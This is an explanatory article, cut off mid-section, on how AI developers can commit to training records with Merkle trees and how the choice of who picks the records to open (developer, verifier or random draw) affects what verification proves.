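# Developer-chosen and verifier-chosen disclosure of AI training records

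## Training records, commitments and openings

A training record is a stored account of part of the computation that produced an AI model. Training repeatedly adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's weights, in response to small batches of data. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, along with logs of the data, settings and hardware. They do this mainly to restart a run after a crash or to trace a mistake. A regulator, an auditor or another state can also compare the developer's claims about a model with these records.

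Every such check involves a developer and a verifier. The developer, which technical papers often call the prover, trained the model, keeps the records and makes the claim. The verifier checks the claim. Developers seldom show everything, so it matters a good deal who picks the records the verifier sees.

### A claim and the records behind it

Suppose a developer says that a training run used 9×10^25 arithmetic operations. That figure is just under the threshold in California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, which imposes obligations on "frontier models". The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that these are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead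 writer, describes the law as based on the idea that companies disclose the evidence for their risk practices and government bodies have the power to verify it. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks.

Developers make claims of this form. In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that most of the Claude models the AI company Anthropic released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training.

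The developer in the example ran 25,000 chips, which together performed 10^19 operations per second, for about 104 days. It divided the run, including later fine-tuning, into 10,000 segments, each consisting of about 15 minutes of consecutive training steps. For simplicity, all the segments are the same size. The developer kept one record for each segment, and a record is the unit of training history that it can show on its own.

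| Field | Content of one record |
|---|---|
| Starting point | Weights and optimizer state before the first step, or hashes of them |
| Data | The batches that the segment used, in order, with hashes of their contents |
| Settings | Model architecture, training code, learning rate, random seeds |
| End point | Weights after the last step, or a hash of them |
| Chip time | Chip type, time window, 6,250 chip-hours |
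| Operation count | 9×10^21 |

(Optimizer state means the running averages that many training methods carry from one step to the next. A later passage explains hashes.)

Published designs largely agree on the core of this list. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020), written at Germany's federal office for information security, has the developer store the weights at each checkpoint, the number of steps taken and the indices of the data used since the previous checkpoint. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same fields for segments of 50 steps, though on models of at most about 500,000 weights, tiny by current standards. The chip-time fields come from a different line of work, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes that companies log every research job with its owner, chip type,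 time window, chip-hours, code and datasets.

Chip time gives only a loose check on the operation count. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a chip can run at anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of its capacity, depending on the work and how engineers set it up. A verifier who wants the count itself has to derive it from the model and the data, or repeat the computation.

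Longer segments need fewer checkpoints, and so less storage, but each segment takes longer to repeat. Each checkpoint of a model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up two terabytes, so the checkpoints in the example would fill about 20 petabytes even without optimizer state. In tests of *OVIG*, a scheme for checking outsourced training, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that keeping evidence every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage by a factor of 1,996 for the language model Qwen3.

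### Why most records stay closed

Handing over all 10,000 records would settle many questions, but neither side wants that. The developer wants to keep the records secret because they amount to a recipe for the model. Baker and colleagues class weights and algorithms as the core intellectual property of AI companies, and their proposals rely on technology that would let a verifier run tests on the material without taking a copy.

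A developer may cooperate with an evaluator and still withhold much of the evidence from the public. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR had close access to Anthropic's internal evidence. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and say where they relied on redacted material, but readers could not examine that material.

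Training data can also contain personal information, and Berghoff gives data protection as one reason to check only parts of a run. However, a partial check does not guarantee confidentiality. Su and colleagues state that their scheme provides no data privacy during a dispute, when the provider has to hand over evidence.

Checking training records takes the verifier a lot of computation. The direct way to check a record is to replay the segment, which means repeating its computation from the starting weights and comparing the result with the recorded one. On chips similar to the developer's, one replay in the example takes 6,250 chip-hours and all 10,000 take 62.5 million, as much as the original run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) observed in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that repeated every run in full would have to spend as much on computing as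 all AI developers combined.

The verifier will look at a few records out of many. It first needs some assurance that the developer will not rewrite a record after the verifier asks for it.

### Hashes and a tree of eight records

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. SHA-256, a common standard, produces a 256-bit hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one digit of an operation count in the file gives an unrelated one. SHA-256 is considered collision resistant, meaning that nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash.

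No one knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash. But anyone can easily guess what a file contains, hash the guess and compare, so a record with only a few plausible contents would leak. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes the usual remedy, in which the developer adds a long random number, or nonce, to the content before hashing it. The nonce hides the content, and collision resistance stops the developer from later producing different content with the same hash.

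The developer could publish 10,000 hashes, one per record. A Merkle tree reduces them to one. Take eight records, write H for the hash function and let a vertical bar mean that two strings stand end to end. The developer hashes each record with its nonce to get h1 to h8, then hashes the results in neighbouring pairs until a single value remains:

```
h12   = H(h1 | h2)      h34   = H(h3 | h4)
h56   = H(h5 | h6)      h78   = H(h7 | h8)
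h1234 = H(h12 | h34)    h5678 = H(h56 | h78)
root  = H(h1234 | h5678)
```

The last value is the Merkle root. The developer publishes it as a commitment, a short public value that fixes the content of all the records without revealing them.

Now the verifier asks for record 5. The developer hands over the record and its nonce, together with three sibling hashes: h6, h78 and h1234. The verifier does the rest alone:

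1. Hash record 5 with its nonce to get h5.
2. Compute h56 from h5 and h6.
3. Compute h5678 from h56 and h78.
4. Compute the root from h1234 and h5678, and compare it with the published one.

If the two roots match, the record is the one the developer committed to. This procedure, called an opening, reveals nothing about the other seven records beyond a few hashes. One of these, h6, is the hash of record 6 itself, and the nonces prevent a verifier from testing guesses about that record against it.

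If the developer now tries to show a more flattering version of record 5, its hash will be different, so the value at the bottom of the path will change. The developer can also supply false siblings, but the path must still end at the published root. Because the true and false paths differ but share a root, two different inputs must have the same hash at some level. The developer would have to find such a collision, which nobody can do in practice. Passing off record 2 as record 5 would also require a collision, because the order of the hashes at each step encodes the record's position in the tree.

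Doubling the number of records adds only one sibling to an opening. For the example's 10,000 records, an opening needs at most 14 siblings, or 448 bytes, far less than the terabytes of weights that a replay requires. If the record holds only hashes of the weights, the developer supplies the weights at the opening, and the verifier hashes them to check that they match the record.

A tree is one of several structures that could be used. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) uses a chain, in which every entry incorporates the one before it, with one entry per training step. Each entry combines compact fingerprints of the weights before and after the step with a hash of the data. On a model with two billion weights, this made training take at most 1.19 times as long. A chain records the order of events well, but to check an early entry against the final value of a simple chain, the verifier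 has to work through all the later entries, which a tree makes unnecessary.

### What a commitment leaves unsettled

A commitment fixes the records, whether or not they are true. If the developer records 9×10^21 operations for a segment that took twice as many, the tree preserves the false number, and the opening of that record will succeed. Berghoff notes that a developer can state an unremarkable number of steps for a segment that contained many more, and that only a check of that segment would show it. Inventing a whole history is not hard either. The crudest way, mentioned by Choi and colleagues, is to declare that training began from weights identical to the finished ones.

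*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* overstates what the root proves when it concludes that the root "cryptographically binds the trainer to the exact dataset used". The root binds the trainer to the dataset that went into the tree, but it doesn't show that the trainer used that dataset. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) correctly notes that people can delete, edit or regenerate ordinary logs after training without leaving a trace. A published root exposes any edit made after publication, but not earlier edits, which are part of what the developer committed to.

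A commitment does not make the records complete, either. Baker and colleagues treat checking the accuracy of what a developer declares and checking for undeclared computing as two separate tasks. A tree built from 10,000 records contains no sign of a segment that the developer left out. The records may even describe the wrong model. Nguyen and colleagues concede that under their protocol someone could commit to segments from one run and submit the model from another. They suggest checking that the end weights of each segment match the starting weights of the next, and that the last segment's end weights match the finished model. This is why the record in the example has both a starting and an end point. The check takes little work, since comparing hashes is enough.

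### Who picks the records

Once the root is published, someone still has to choose which records to open. The developer may choose them, for example by offering 50 records that it considers representative. This is the easiest arrangement for the developer because it can withhold its most sensitive segments, but it can also withhold any embarrassing ones.

The verifier may instead choose any records it wants to see, following a tip or an odd entry. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a similar arrangement, a plan to embed outside evaluators who would have access comparable to that of internal risk teams. The verifier's legal powers determine how far it can insist on its choices. A developer may also suspect that the verifier is looking for trade secrets, and if the verifier's choices are predictable, the developer can hide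 things in records the verifier is unlikely to check.

A random draw that neither party controls can also make the choice. Baker and colleagues would have a verifier repeat training between randomly sampled pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, and Su and colleagues select segments at random only after the provider has posted its commitment. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish descriptions of, for example, 30 projects sampled in proportion to the computing they used. If a company ran such a draw privately, nobody outside could tell its first draw from its tenth, so the company could still choose what to disclose by redrawing.

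Suppose the developer in the running example is dishonest. To push the true total past 10^26, it has to hide a little over 10^25 operations, which it could do by stating half of the segment's real count in each of 1,112 records and keeping the other 8,888 honest. The verifier opens 50 records, replays every one and finds nothing wrong. If the developer picked the 50, it could have guaranteed that result by picking only honest records, and could have done the same with 500 or 5,000. If the 50 were drawn at random, all of them would have had to miss the 1,112 false records by luck. The verifier therefore needs to know how much it can infer from k clean openings about the 10,000 − k records that stay closed.

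## What records picked by the developer can prove

A clean record supports the developer's claim only if it would have been harder to produce had the claim been false. The likelihood ratio measures this support by dividing the chance of seeing the opened records if the claim is true by the chance of seeing them if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the records were equally likely either way, so the verifier has learned nothing about the claim. By Bayes' rule, the verifier multiplies its earlier odds on the claim by this ratio to get its new odds.

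### One hundred clean records

Suppose the verifier wants to tell an honest developer from one with 500 faulty records among its 10,000, where a faulty record is one that would fail the check if the verifier opened it. The verifier replays all 100 records it sees and finds them clean.

An honest developer can always produce 100 clean records. The dishonest one can too if it does the picking, because it has 9,500 to choose from. If the records are drawn at random instead, the first is clean with probability 0.95 and each later one with nearly the same probability, so the chance that all 100 are clean is about 0.95^100, or 0.6%.

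```
developer picks:   1 / 1               =  1
random draw:       1 / 0.95^100        ≈  170
```

A verifier that started at even odds that the claim is true ends at 170 to 1 after the random draw, a probability of 99.4%. One that started at 10% ends at about 95%. If the developer picked the records, neither verifier's probability changes.

When the developer picks the records, the ratio stays at 1 for up to 9,500 of them, because the dishonest developer has that many clean ones to show. In general, k clean records picked by the developer prove that at least k records are clean, so at most N − k are faulty. That is enough for some claims. A developer that says it used licensed data in at least 100 segments can prove it by opening 100 such segments, no matter who chose them. But a claim that a run stayed under a compute threshold, or never used certain data, covers every record. If the developer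 picks 100 clean records to support such a claim, as many as 9,900 others could still be faulty.

The verifier may be unsure whether the developer picked the 100 records at random. Let q be the probability that a dishonest developer would have done so. The chance that such a developer shows 100 clean records is then (1 − q) + 0.006q. The likelihood ratio is about 2 when q is 0.5 and about 9.5 when q is 0.9. Until the clean records run out, showing more of them cannot raise the ratio above 1/(1 − q), which is 10 when q is 0.9.

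### Why the selection rule is part of the evidence

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, makes the general point with a coin. The coin comes up heads either two times in three or one time in three, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and then reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky's answer is that the probability of a heads-biased coin could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose what to report. Working it out for a few rules gives a wide spread:

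| How the speaker chose what to report | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Settled on flips 4, 6 and 9 before looking | 89% |
| Looked at all ten, then picked three heads at random | 59% |
| Looked at all ten and reported every head | 6% |

The report "three flips were heads" is true in all three cases, and its wording is identical. Someone who updates only on that statement ignores which case produced it, the most useful thing they could know.

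The Monty Hall problem, which Yudkowsky also uses, has the same structure. A contestant picks one of three doors, behind one of which is $100,000. The host opens another door, shows an empty room and offers a switch. If the host always opens an empty door, switching wins two times in three. If the host opens door 2 regardless of what is behind it, and it happens to be empty, the two remaining doors are equally good. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already found the money, switching always loses. The contestant sees the same empty room in all three cases, but whether to switch depends on the host's rule for opening doors.

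Yudkowsky also warns that people can use "that evidence was filtered" as an excuse to ignore anything they dislike. Filtered evidence can still be useful, and weak evidence can count against the party that offers it. In the discussion under the essay, Yudkowsky argues that a listener's confidence should rise with each point a one-sided advocate makes, then drop when the advocate stops, since stopping rules out further points. If a verifier asks for 100 clean records and gets only 60, the shortfall is informative, because even a developer with 500 faulty records could easily have found 100 clean ones. The verifier still has to ask whether the other 40 were faulty or merely secret.

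### A leaderboard with unpublished entries

AI companies already choose which results to publish, and researchers have measured some of the effect. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that scores models by the votes of users, who compare answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the organisers let a few companies test many private variants of a model and publish only their preferred score. Meta tested 27 such variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

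Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of those 27, so they ran their own test. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organisers that the copies were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

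The 17-point gap between the identical copies is noise, because each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. But a company that publishes only the higher score turns that noise into a better rank. The gain grows with the number of attempts. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 27 equally good variants will score, on average, about two standard deviations above their true level. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but any company could repeat the test with identical copies.

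Every score on the leaderboard came from real votes, but readers didn't know how many other scores had gone unpublished. Singh and colleagues first propose publishing every score permanently, including those of private variants. Selection has a milder effect here than it would on training records. It raised the Aya scores by a few dozen points at most, whereas a developer that picks its own records can completely hide 500 faulty ones.

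### Unraveling

Economists have a well-known argument, however, that a party free to hide whatever it likes will end up hiding nothing if its audience is sceptical enough. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Ying Gao, 2023) traces this argument to separate 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

Suppose ten sellers have goods of quality 1 to 10, one at each level. Each seller can prove its quality or stay silent, and buyers pay silent sellers the average quality they expect from that group. If everyone stays silent, buyers pay 5.5, so every seller with quality 6 or more does better by proving it. Buyers then infer that the silent sellers have qualities from 1 to 5 and pay them 3, so the sellers at 4 and 5 prove their quality too. The payment falls to 2, and the seller at 3 does the same. It then falls to 1.5, which gives the seller at 2 a reason to prove its quality. Only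 the seller at 1 has nothing to gain, so buyers can infer that a silent seller has the lowest quality. Economists call this process unraveling.

Training records could work the same way. The verifier announces that it will treat every closed record as faulty. An honest developer then opens all 10,000, while a developer with 500 faulty records can open no more than 9,500 clean ones. It doesn't matter that the developer picks which records to open, because it gains nothing by keeping any closed.

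A verifier can treat withheld records as an admission of wrongdoing only if disclosure is inexpensive. Opening and replaying every training record is expensive, and a developer may keep 9,900 of them closed for reasons of secrecy or cost. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, note that unraveling does not apply when the rules let a sender show only part of its evidence. A verifier that can replay only 100 records has imposed such a rule.

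The audience also has to know how much evidence exists. Gao describes a 1985 model by Ronald Dye in which the sender may hold one piece of evidence or none. A sender with bad evidence stays silent, and the audience can't tell it from a sender with none. Gao extends this model to large datasets, assuming that it is easier to verify that data are real than that they are complete. A sender whose data look bad leaves out observations until the rest looks like the full dataset of a sender in a better position.

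This imitation is easy with training records. A developer with 10,000 records can discard the 500 faulty ones and present the other 9,500 as its whole history. A verifier that does not know how long the run was cannot tell this developer from an honest one that has only 9,500 records. In Gao's model, the audience responds by being partly suspicious of every sender. This hurts senders with good news or little data, who are doubted even though they disclose everything, and benefits senders with a lot of data and bad news. The outcome moves closer to full disclosure as the audience becomes less uncertain about the size of the dataset. Knowing N therefore helps the verifier considerably, even before it opens any records.

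Even where full disclosure is easy and the audience knows what evidence exists, people may not draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were correct on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the withheld information, at least without repeated feedback. Burdea and colleagues report in their review of similar experiments that repetition and feedback bring people's behaviour closer to what the theory predicts.

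A professional verifier could do better than laboratory subjects by writing its scepticism into a rule. But it would get little of the feedback that helped them, because it would examine few training runs and seldom learn what a closed record contained. Scepticism also cannot solve the problem of cost, because a sceptical verifier cannot tell an honest developer that keeps 9,900 records closed from a dishonest one that does the same.

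### The best results from a known pool

A sample picked by an interested party is sometimes better than a random one. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) compares an evaluator who sees k random results with one who sees the k highest of N. Each result is the quantity of interest plus random noise. The second evaluator knows that the researcher picked the highest results and knows N.

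When noise is normally distributed, the evaluator always gains from selection. If a single result has a standard deviation of 1, the best of ten is 1.54 higher on average but has a standard deviation of only 0.59, because the top of a normal sample tends to fall in a narrow range. An evaluator who knows that the researcher picked the best of ten can subtract 1.54 and get a more precise measurement than one random result would have given.

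With exponential noise, the evaluator is worse off seeing the best of ten results than a single random one. The upper tail is fatter, so the best result varies more, with a standard deviation of 1.24 instead of 1. The Gumbel distribution, which engineers use to model extremes such as floods, is the boundary between noise that makes selection help the evaluator and noise that makes it hurt. Picking the best of many Gumbel results shifts the distribution upward without changing its shape, so an evaluator who knows the size of the pool is neither better nor worse off.

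For a single reported result, the exact effect of a larger pool on accuracy depends on F, the cumulative distribution function of the noise. A larger pool makes the result more accurate if −log F is logconcave, meaning that the logarithm of −log F curves downward, and less accurate if −log F is logconvex. For several reported results, Di Tillio and colleagues put a similar condition on f/F, where f is the density of the noise. The published version, *Strategic sample selection* (2021), uses extreme value theory to calculate how much information remains as the pool grows without limit.

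Letting a researcher choose what to disclose may also leave the evaluator better off, because a researcher who expects to benefit from selection has a reason to collect more data. This argument is weaker for a developer, which keeps most of its training records anyway.

The result depends on a condition about the kind of data. Di Tillio and colleagues note that binary data violate it, and a check that sorts records into clean and faulty produces binary data. If a developer picks the best 100 of 10,000 records, all 100 will be clean whether none of the 10,000 are faulty or 500 are. The two cases differ only in the lowest-ranked records, which the developer does not pick.

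The theory would better suit a question about a numerical average, such as how efficiently the developer's chips ran. If efficiency followed a normal distribution across segments with a known spread, a verifier could estimate the average well from the 100 highest figures out of a known 10,000. This works only because a change in the average moves every figure, including the highest ones. A developer that hides computation in 500 segments can leave the figures for the other segments unchanged, so the top 100 would show nothing unusual.

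The verifier may also not know how many records the developer chose from. Di Tillio and colleagues find that this uncertainty tends to hurt the evaluator, although selected results can still be more informative than random ones.

### One fact to check

Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein studied a receiver that has time to check only one fact before it accepts or rejects a sender's request. In their 2004 model, the sender makes a claim about several facts and the receiver chooses one to check. In their 2006 model, the sender chooses a fact and proves it. Burdea and colleagues explain that the receiver's best rule gives it the same expected payoff in both models, so in theory it loses nothing by letting the sender choose.

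Burdea and colleagues turned the models into a card game that shows the reason. The sender gets two cards, each worth 1 to 9, and the hand is good if they add up to 11 or more. Of the 81 possible hands, 36 are good. The sender always wants the receiver to accept, while the receiver wants to accept good hands and reject bad ones. With no evidence, the receiver does best to reject every hand, which is right 56% of the time.

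Now the receiver sees one card. Its best rule is to accept only hands with a card of 7 or higher. This rule gives the right answer for 66 of the 81 hands, or 81%. It wrongly rejects three good hands (5 and 6 in either order, and a pair of sixes) and wrongly accepts twelve bad ones, such as 7 and 1. The receiver sees the higher card whether the sender or the receiver picks. If the sender picks, it shows that card. If the receiver picks, it checks whichever card the sender claims is higher, so a sender with a bad hand has to tell the truth about its high card and can lie only about the low one.

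That equality holds for the best equilibrium, meaning the best outcome for the receiver in which neither side could gain by changing its behaviour alone. The worst equilibria differ widely. When the receiver picks the card, it can always ignore the sender, check a card at random and accept on a 6 or higher, which is right for 75% of hands. When the sender picks, there is an equilibrium in which senders with good hands show their lower card, the receiver rejects everyone and the evidence does not improve its decisions.

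Burdea and colleagues tested which outcome people would reach by having 540 participants play in a laboratory at the University of Nottingham. Each played 30 rounds with changing partners, and receivers earned a point for each correct decision. Some groups played with an easier threshold of 9.

| Who picks the card | Average points, threshold 11 | Average points, threshold 9 | Best equilibrium, threshold 11 | Worst equilibrium, threshold 11 |
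|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (claims only) | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Receiver | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Sender | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.56 |

Seeing a card helped receivers a great deal, but who picked it made no statistically significant difference to their earnings, although senders and receivers picked differently. When the threshold was 11 and the sender claimed a good hand, senders picking the card showed their higher one 96% of the time. Receivers picking the card checked the higher claim only 65% of the time, more like auditors trying to catch a liar, and found a false claim in 30% of cases. They saw fewer high cards but caught more lies, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

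*Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019) shows how a single check can reveal even more if it is chosen at random. Suppose a firm wants to know the sum of a job candidate's skills in maths and coding, but can test only one of them. It asks the candidate what share of the total comes from maths, then gives the maths test with that probability and the coding test otherwise.

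Suppose the candidate has 0.6 in maths and 0.3 in coding, so maths makes up two-thirds of the total. If the candidate reports this share honestly, the firm can test either skill, work out the other, and arrive at the true total of 0.9. If the candidate instead reports a share of one-half, the firm will conclude that the total is 1.2 after a maths test and 0.6 after a coding test. The firm gives each test half the time, so its average estimate is still 0.9 and the candidate gains nothing by lying.

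The method works when the candidate's payoff is submodular, which roughly means that an improvement in one skill is worth no more to a candidate who is strong in the other skill than to one who is weak in it. It cannot work when the payoff is strictly supermodular, so that the improvement is worth more to the stronger candidate. The firm must also commit to the testing odds in advance, and the candidate must believe the commitment.

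### From two cards to 10,000 records

These results all rely on one fact being strong evidence about the whole. In the card game, the receiver sees half of the hand, and a 9 by itself makes a total of 11 likely. But a verifier that opens 100 records out of 10,000 sees only 1% of them, and if the developer decided where to put the faults, finding one clean record is almost no evidence about the next.

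The Glazer–Rubinstein equality does not hold at this scale. Suppose the developer is equally likely to have no faulty records or 500, and the verifier will accept any 100 clean ones. If the developer picks the records, the verifier's verdict is right half the time. If the records are drawn at random, it is right 99.7% of the time. The verifier could do better than half without a random draw by announcing that it will accept only records with certain numbers. But then the verifier is in effect choosing the records, and if it names them before the developer has fixed their contents, the developer can put its faults in other records.

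Carroll and Egorov's method does not fully carry over to training records, because a single faulty record makes the developer's whole claim false. A high score in coding can make up for a low one in maths, but 9,999 honest records do not make up for one that hides a forbidden dataset. A developer with one faulty record gains nothing by admitting it, and if it claims to have none, one random check will expose the lie only once in 10,000 times. It will therefore lie. Changing the odds of checking each record cannot make a single check deter it, because some record will always have a chance of 1 in 10,000 or less of being checked. A random check with odds set in advance is still useful, but the number of records it must open to be strong enough is a sample-size question.

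The model in *Checking Cheap Talk* (Ian Ball and Xin Gao, 2025) comes closest to the structure of training records. A seller's product has N attributes, each good or bad. The seller recommends the ones it considers best, and the buyer checks one of these at random and buys if it is good. If j attributes are good and the seller recommends r of them, the check succeeds with probability min(j, r)/r. With 9,500 good attributes and 100 recommendations, the check always succeeds, and the likelihood ratio is again 1. Ball and Gao show that similar equilibria exist when the buyer can check several attributes.

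In the model, a buyer rationally follows the recommendations only if the product would still be worth the price when a recommended attribute is good and an unrecommended one is bad. For example, a shopper may be happy to buy a phone with a good camera and a poor speaker. But a verifier that must reject a claim over one bad record has no reason to follow such recommendations, and would do better to open the records that the developer did not recommend.

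### What the developer gains by giving up the choice

An honest developer can be better off when records are drawn at random than when it chooses them itself. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) shows how the power to choose can hurt whoever holds it, though its model is about policy proposals rather than records.

A proposer has several workable policies and proposes one to a responder, who can approve it or keep things as they are. Each policy is worth x to the proposer and 2 − x to the responder, where x varies at random with an average of 1. The average policy therefore benefits both equally, and 86% of policies leave both better off. But the proposer prefers a high x, and the responder loses when x is above 2. A responder that can never judge the proposal should approve it if the proposer has at most three policies to choose from. With four, the proposer's favourite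 has an average x of 2.08, so the responder would lose on average and should refuse.

The main example has eight policies, and the responder has a one-in-four chance of being able to judge the proposal. The proposer offers something good for both about 84% of the time, because the responder may be informed and an uninformed one is suspicious. Yet an uninformed responder approves only about 17% of the time, because it cannot tell proposals that are good for both from the rest. Overall, two-thirds of proposals fail.

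| Who picks from the eight policies | Proposer's payoff | Responder's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Random draw | 0.90 | 1.03 |

When the policy is picked at random, an uninformed responder can trust that it is an average one and always approves. The proposer gives up its favourite policies but still earns 55% more. It would earn even more, 1.47, if it could commit to proposing only policies that benefit both sides, but an uninformed responder cannot check that promise.

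The parallel with training records is only partial. A verifier can judge any record it replays, so it is uncertain only about the records that stay closed. The proposer's gain is also an average over good and bad sets of policies, whereas a developer knows what is in its records when it decides whether to accept a draw. A developer with 500 faulty records would rather choose which ones to disclose. An honest developer gains from accepting the draw, because 100 clean records then give a likelihood ratio of about 170, instead of the 1 they would give if the developer had picked them.

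The random draw in the model is also from a set of policies that the proposer cannot alter. A developer can rewrite or replace its records until it commits to them, so if the draw came earlier, the developer could clean up the selected records before the verifier opened them.

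## Committing to all records before any are chosen

The commit-then-challenge protocol fixes the records before the draw by taking its steps in this order:

1. The two sides settle what a record contains, how much training it covers, how many records the verifier will open and what counts as a failure.
2. The developer publishes the Merkle root and the number of records, N, with a timestamp.
3. Both sides wait for a public random value, the seed, that did not exist when the root appeared.
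4. Anyone can now compute the challenge, the list of records to open, from the seed.
5. The developer opens the listed records.
6. The verifier checks them.
7. The verifier accepts or rejects the claim under the rule from step 1.

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 records are faulty, slightly fewer than the 1,112 that the dishonest developer needed to stay under the compute threshold. If the verifier opens 29 records at random, the developer escapes detection with probability 0.9^29, or 4.7%. Nguyen and colleagues use the same calculation to show that 29 openings give a 95% chance of detection. If a step is skipped or done out of order, the developer is more likely to escape, and sometimes certain to.

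### Settling the format

If the developer could divide its run into records however it liked, it could put the tenth of the run that used a forbidden dataset into one very long record and split the rest into 9,999 short ones. A draw of 29 records would include the long one only 0.29% of the time. The developer could also pad the tree with 90,000 trivial records, which would lower the faulty share from 10% to 1%, and a draw of 29 would then miss every faulty record 75% of the time.

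In Su and colleagues' scheme, the customer rather than the provider publishes the number of training steps and the length of each interval before training starts. The auditing committee then checks that every opened interval begins and ends at the scheduled steps.

The developer can still lie about how many steps a segment contained. As a partial remedy, Berghoff considers drawing records more often if the weights changed unusually much between their start and end points. But an attacker could falsify the neighbouring records to spread the change out, and the verifier would do no better than by drawing at random. An independent limit on chip time helps more, because it caps the computation that any one record can hide.

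The developer has to state N along with the root, since the number of records can't be determined from the root alone. The same seed gives a different list for 10,000 records than for 9,999. A developer that could state N after seeing the seed would try one value after another, falsely claiming that a few entries were padding, until the list contained no faulty records. This would take about 21 tries on average.

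### Publishing the root and waiting

The timestamp has to come from someone other than the developer. Otherwise the developer could wait for the seed, build a tree to suit it and claim the tree already existed. Nguyen et al. and Su et al. both put the root on a shared ledger that nobody can edit without being noticed. Berghoff also requires a digital signature on the root, which prevents anyone from substituting a different root.

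Chips could produce some of these commitments automatically. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal by Yonadav Shavit in which firmware on the chip periodically saves a snapshot of the weights, hashes it, and stores the hash or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. Inspectors later analyse the logs of a sample of chips.

How long the two sides should wait between the commitment and the seed depends on where the seed comes from. The storage network Filecoin runs a similar protocol, in which companies prove that they hold the data they are paid to store. *Non Interactive PoRep*, a proposal to change that protocol, explains that a company first publishes its commitment and puts down a deposit, then waits 150 rounds of the blockchain, about 75 minutes, for the seed. If the wait were shorter, someone able to attack the chain's consensus could fake storage.

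The two sides must also agree in advance which seed will count, for example the first value that a randomness beacon publishes after noon the next day. If the developer could pick among several later values, each would give it another 4.7% chance.

### A challenge the developer can foresee

If the seed comes before the root, the developer knows the 29 record numbers while it is preparing its records. It can compute those 29 segments honestly, which takes 0.29% of the run, and put anything in the other 9,971. It will certainly pass, so the likelihood ratio is back to 1, as it was when the developer picked the records itself.

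A fixed rule set by the verifier fails in the same way. Suppose the verifier announces that it will open record 1 and every 345th record after it, again 29 in total. The developer will then put its faults in the records that won't be opened. Berghoff therefore insists that the transitions to check "must not be known beforehand".

The rule can fail even if it isn't public, because a verifier may have habits, such as checking the beginning and end of training and the hours around each crash. The developer is certain to escape if it can identify 1,000 records that the verifier will not open and put its faults there, even if it can't predict which records the verifier will open.

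A uniform random draw removes this advantage because every set of 29 records is equally likely. The developer has a 4.7% chance of escaping detection whether it groups its 1,000 faulty records together, spreads them evenly or puts them where an inspector would be unlikely to look. A verifier could get the same protection by drawing numbers privately after the commitment, but nobody else could confirm that the draw was fair.

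### Opening, checking and deciding

The developer has to open every record on the list. Suppose the verifier lets the developer replace up to three records it calls too sensitive with clean ones it chooses. A random list of 29 contains at most three faulty records 67% of the time, so allowing these replacements raises the developer's chance of escaping detection from 4.7% to 67%.

Replaying a segment on different chips gives slightly different weights, so the verifier needs a tolerance. In Su and colleagues' scheme, the customer publishes the tolerance before the provider starts training. A verifier that set it after seeing the results could widen it for a developer it favoured, or narrow it to fail an honest one.

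The decision rule can be simple, as in Su and colleagues' scheme, which pays the provider only if all the sampled intervals pass. But it must also cover what happens after a failure. A developer that can withdraw a failed claim, change its tree and try again as though nothing had happened will succeed within ten attempts 38% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues let a scientist try again after a rejection, but their ledger records every attempt and its verdict, so anyone can see how many it took.

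### Taking the challenge from the root itself

Waiting for a seed is inconvenient, and both sides have to trust its source. The Fiat–Shamir method, named after the cryptographers Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, does without one. Orrù and Yun (2026), in *Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, define it as replacing the verifier's random messages with the output of a cryptographic hash function. For protocols in which one side commits and then opens a selection, *Efficient NIZKs and Signatures from Commit-and-Open Protocols in the QROM* (2022) gives the challenge as a hash of the statement to be proved and the commitment. With training records, this becomes:

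```
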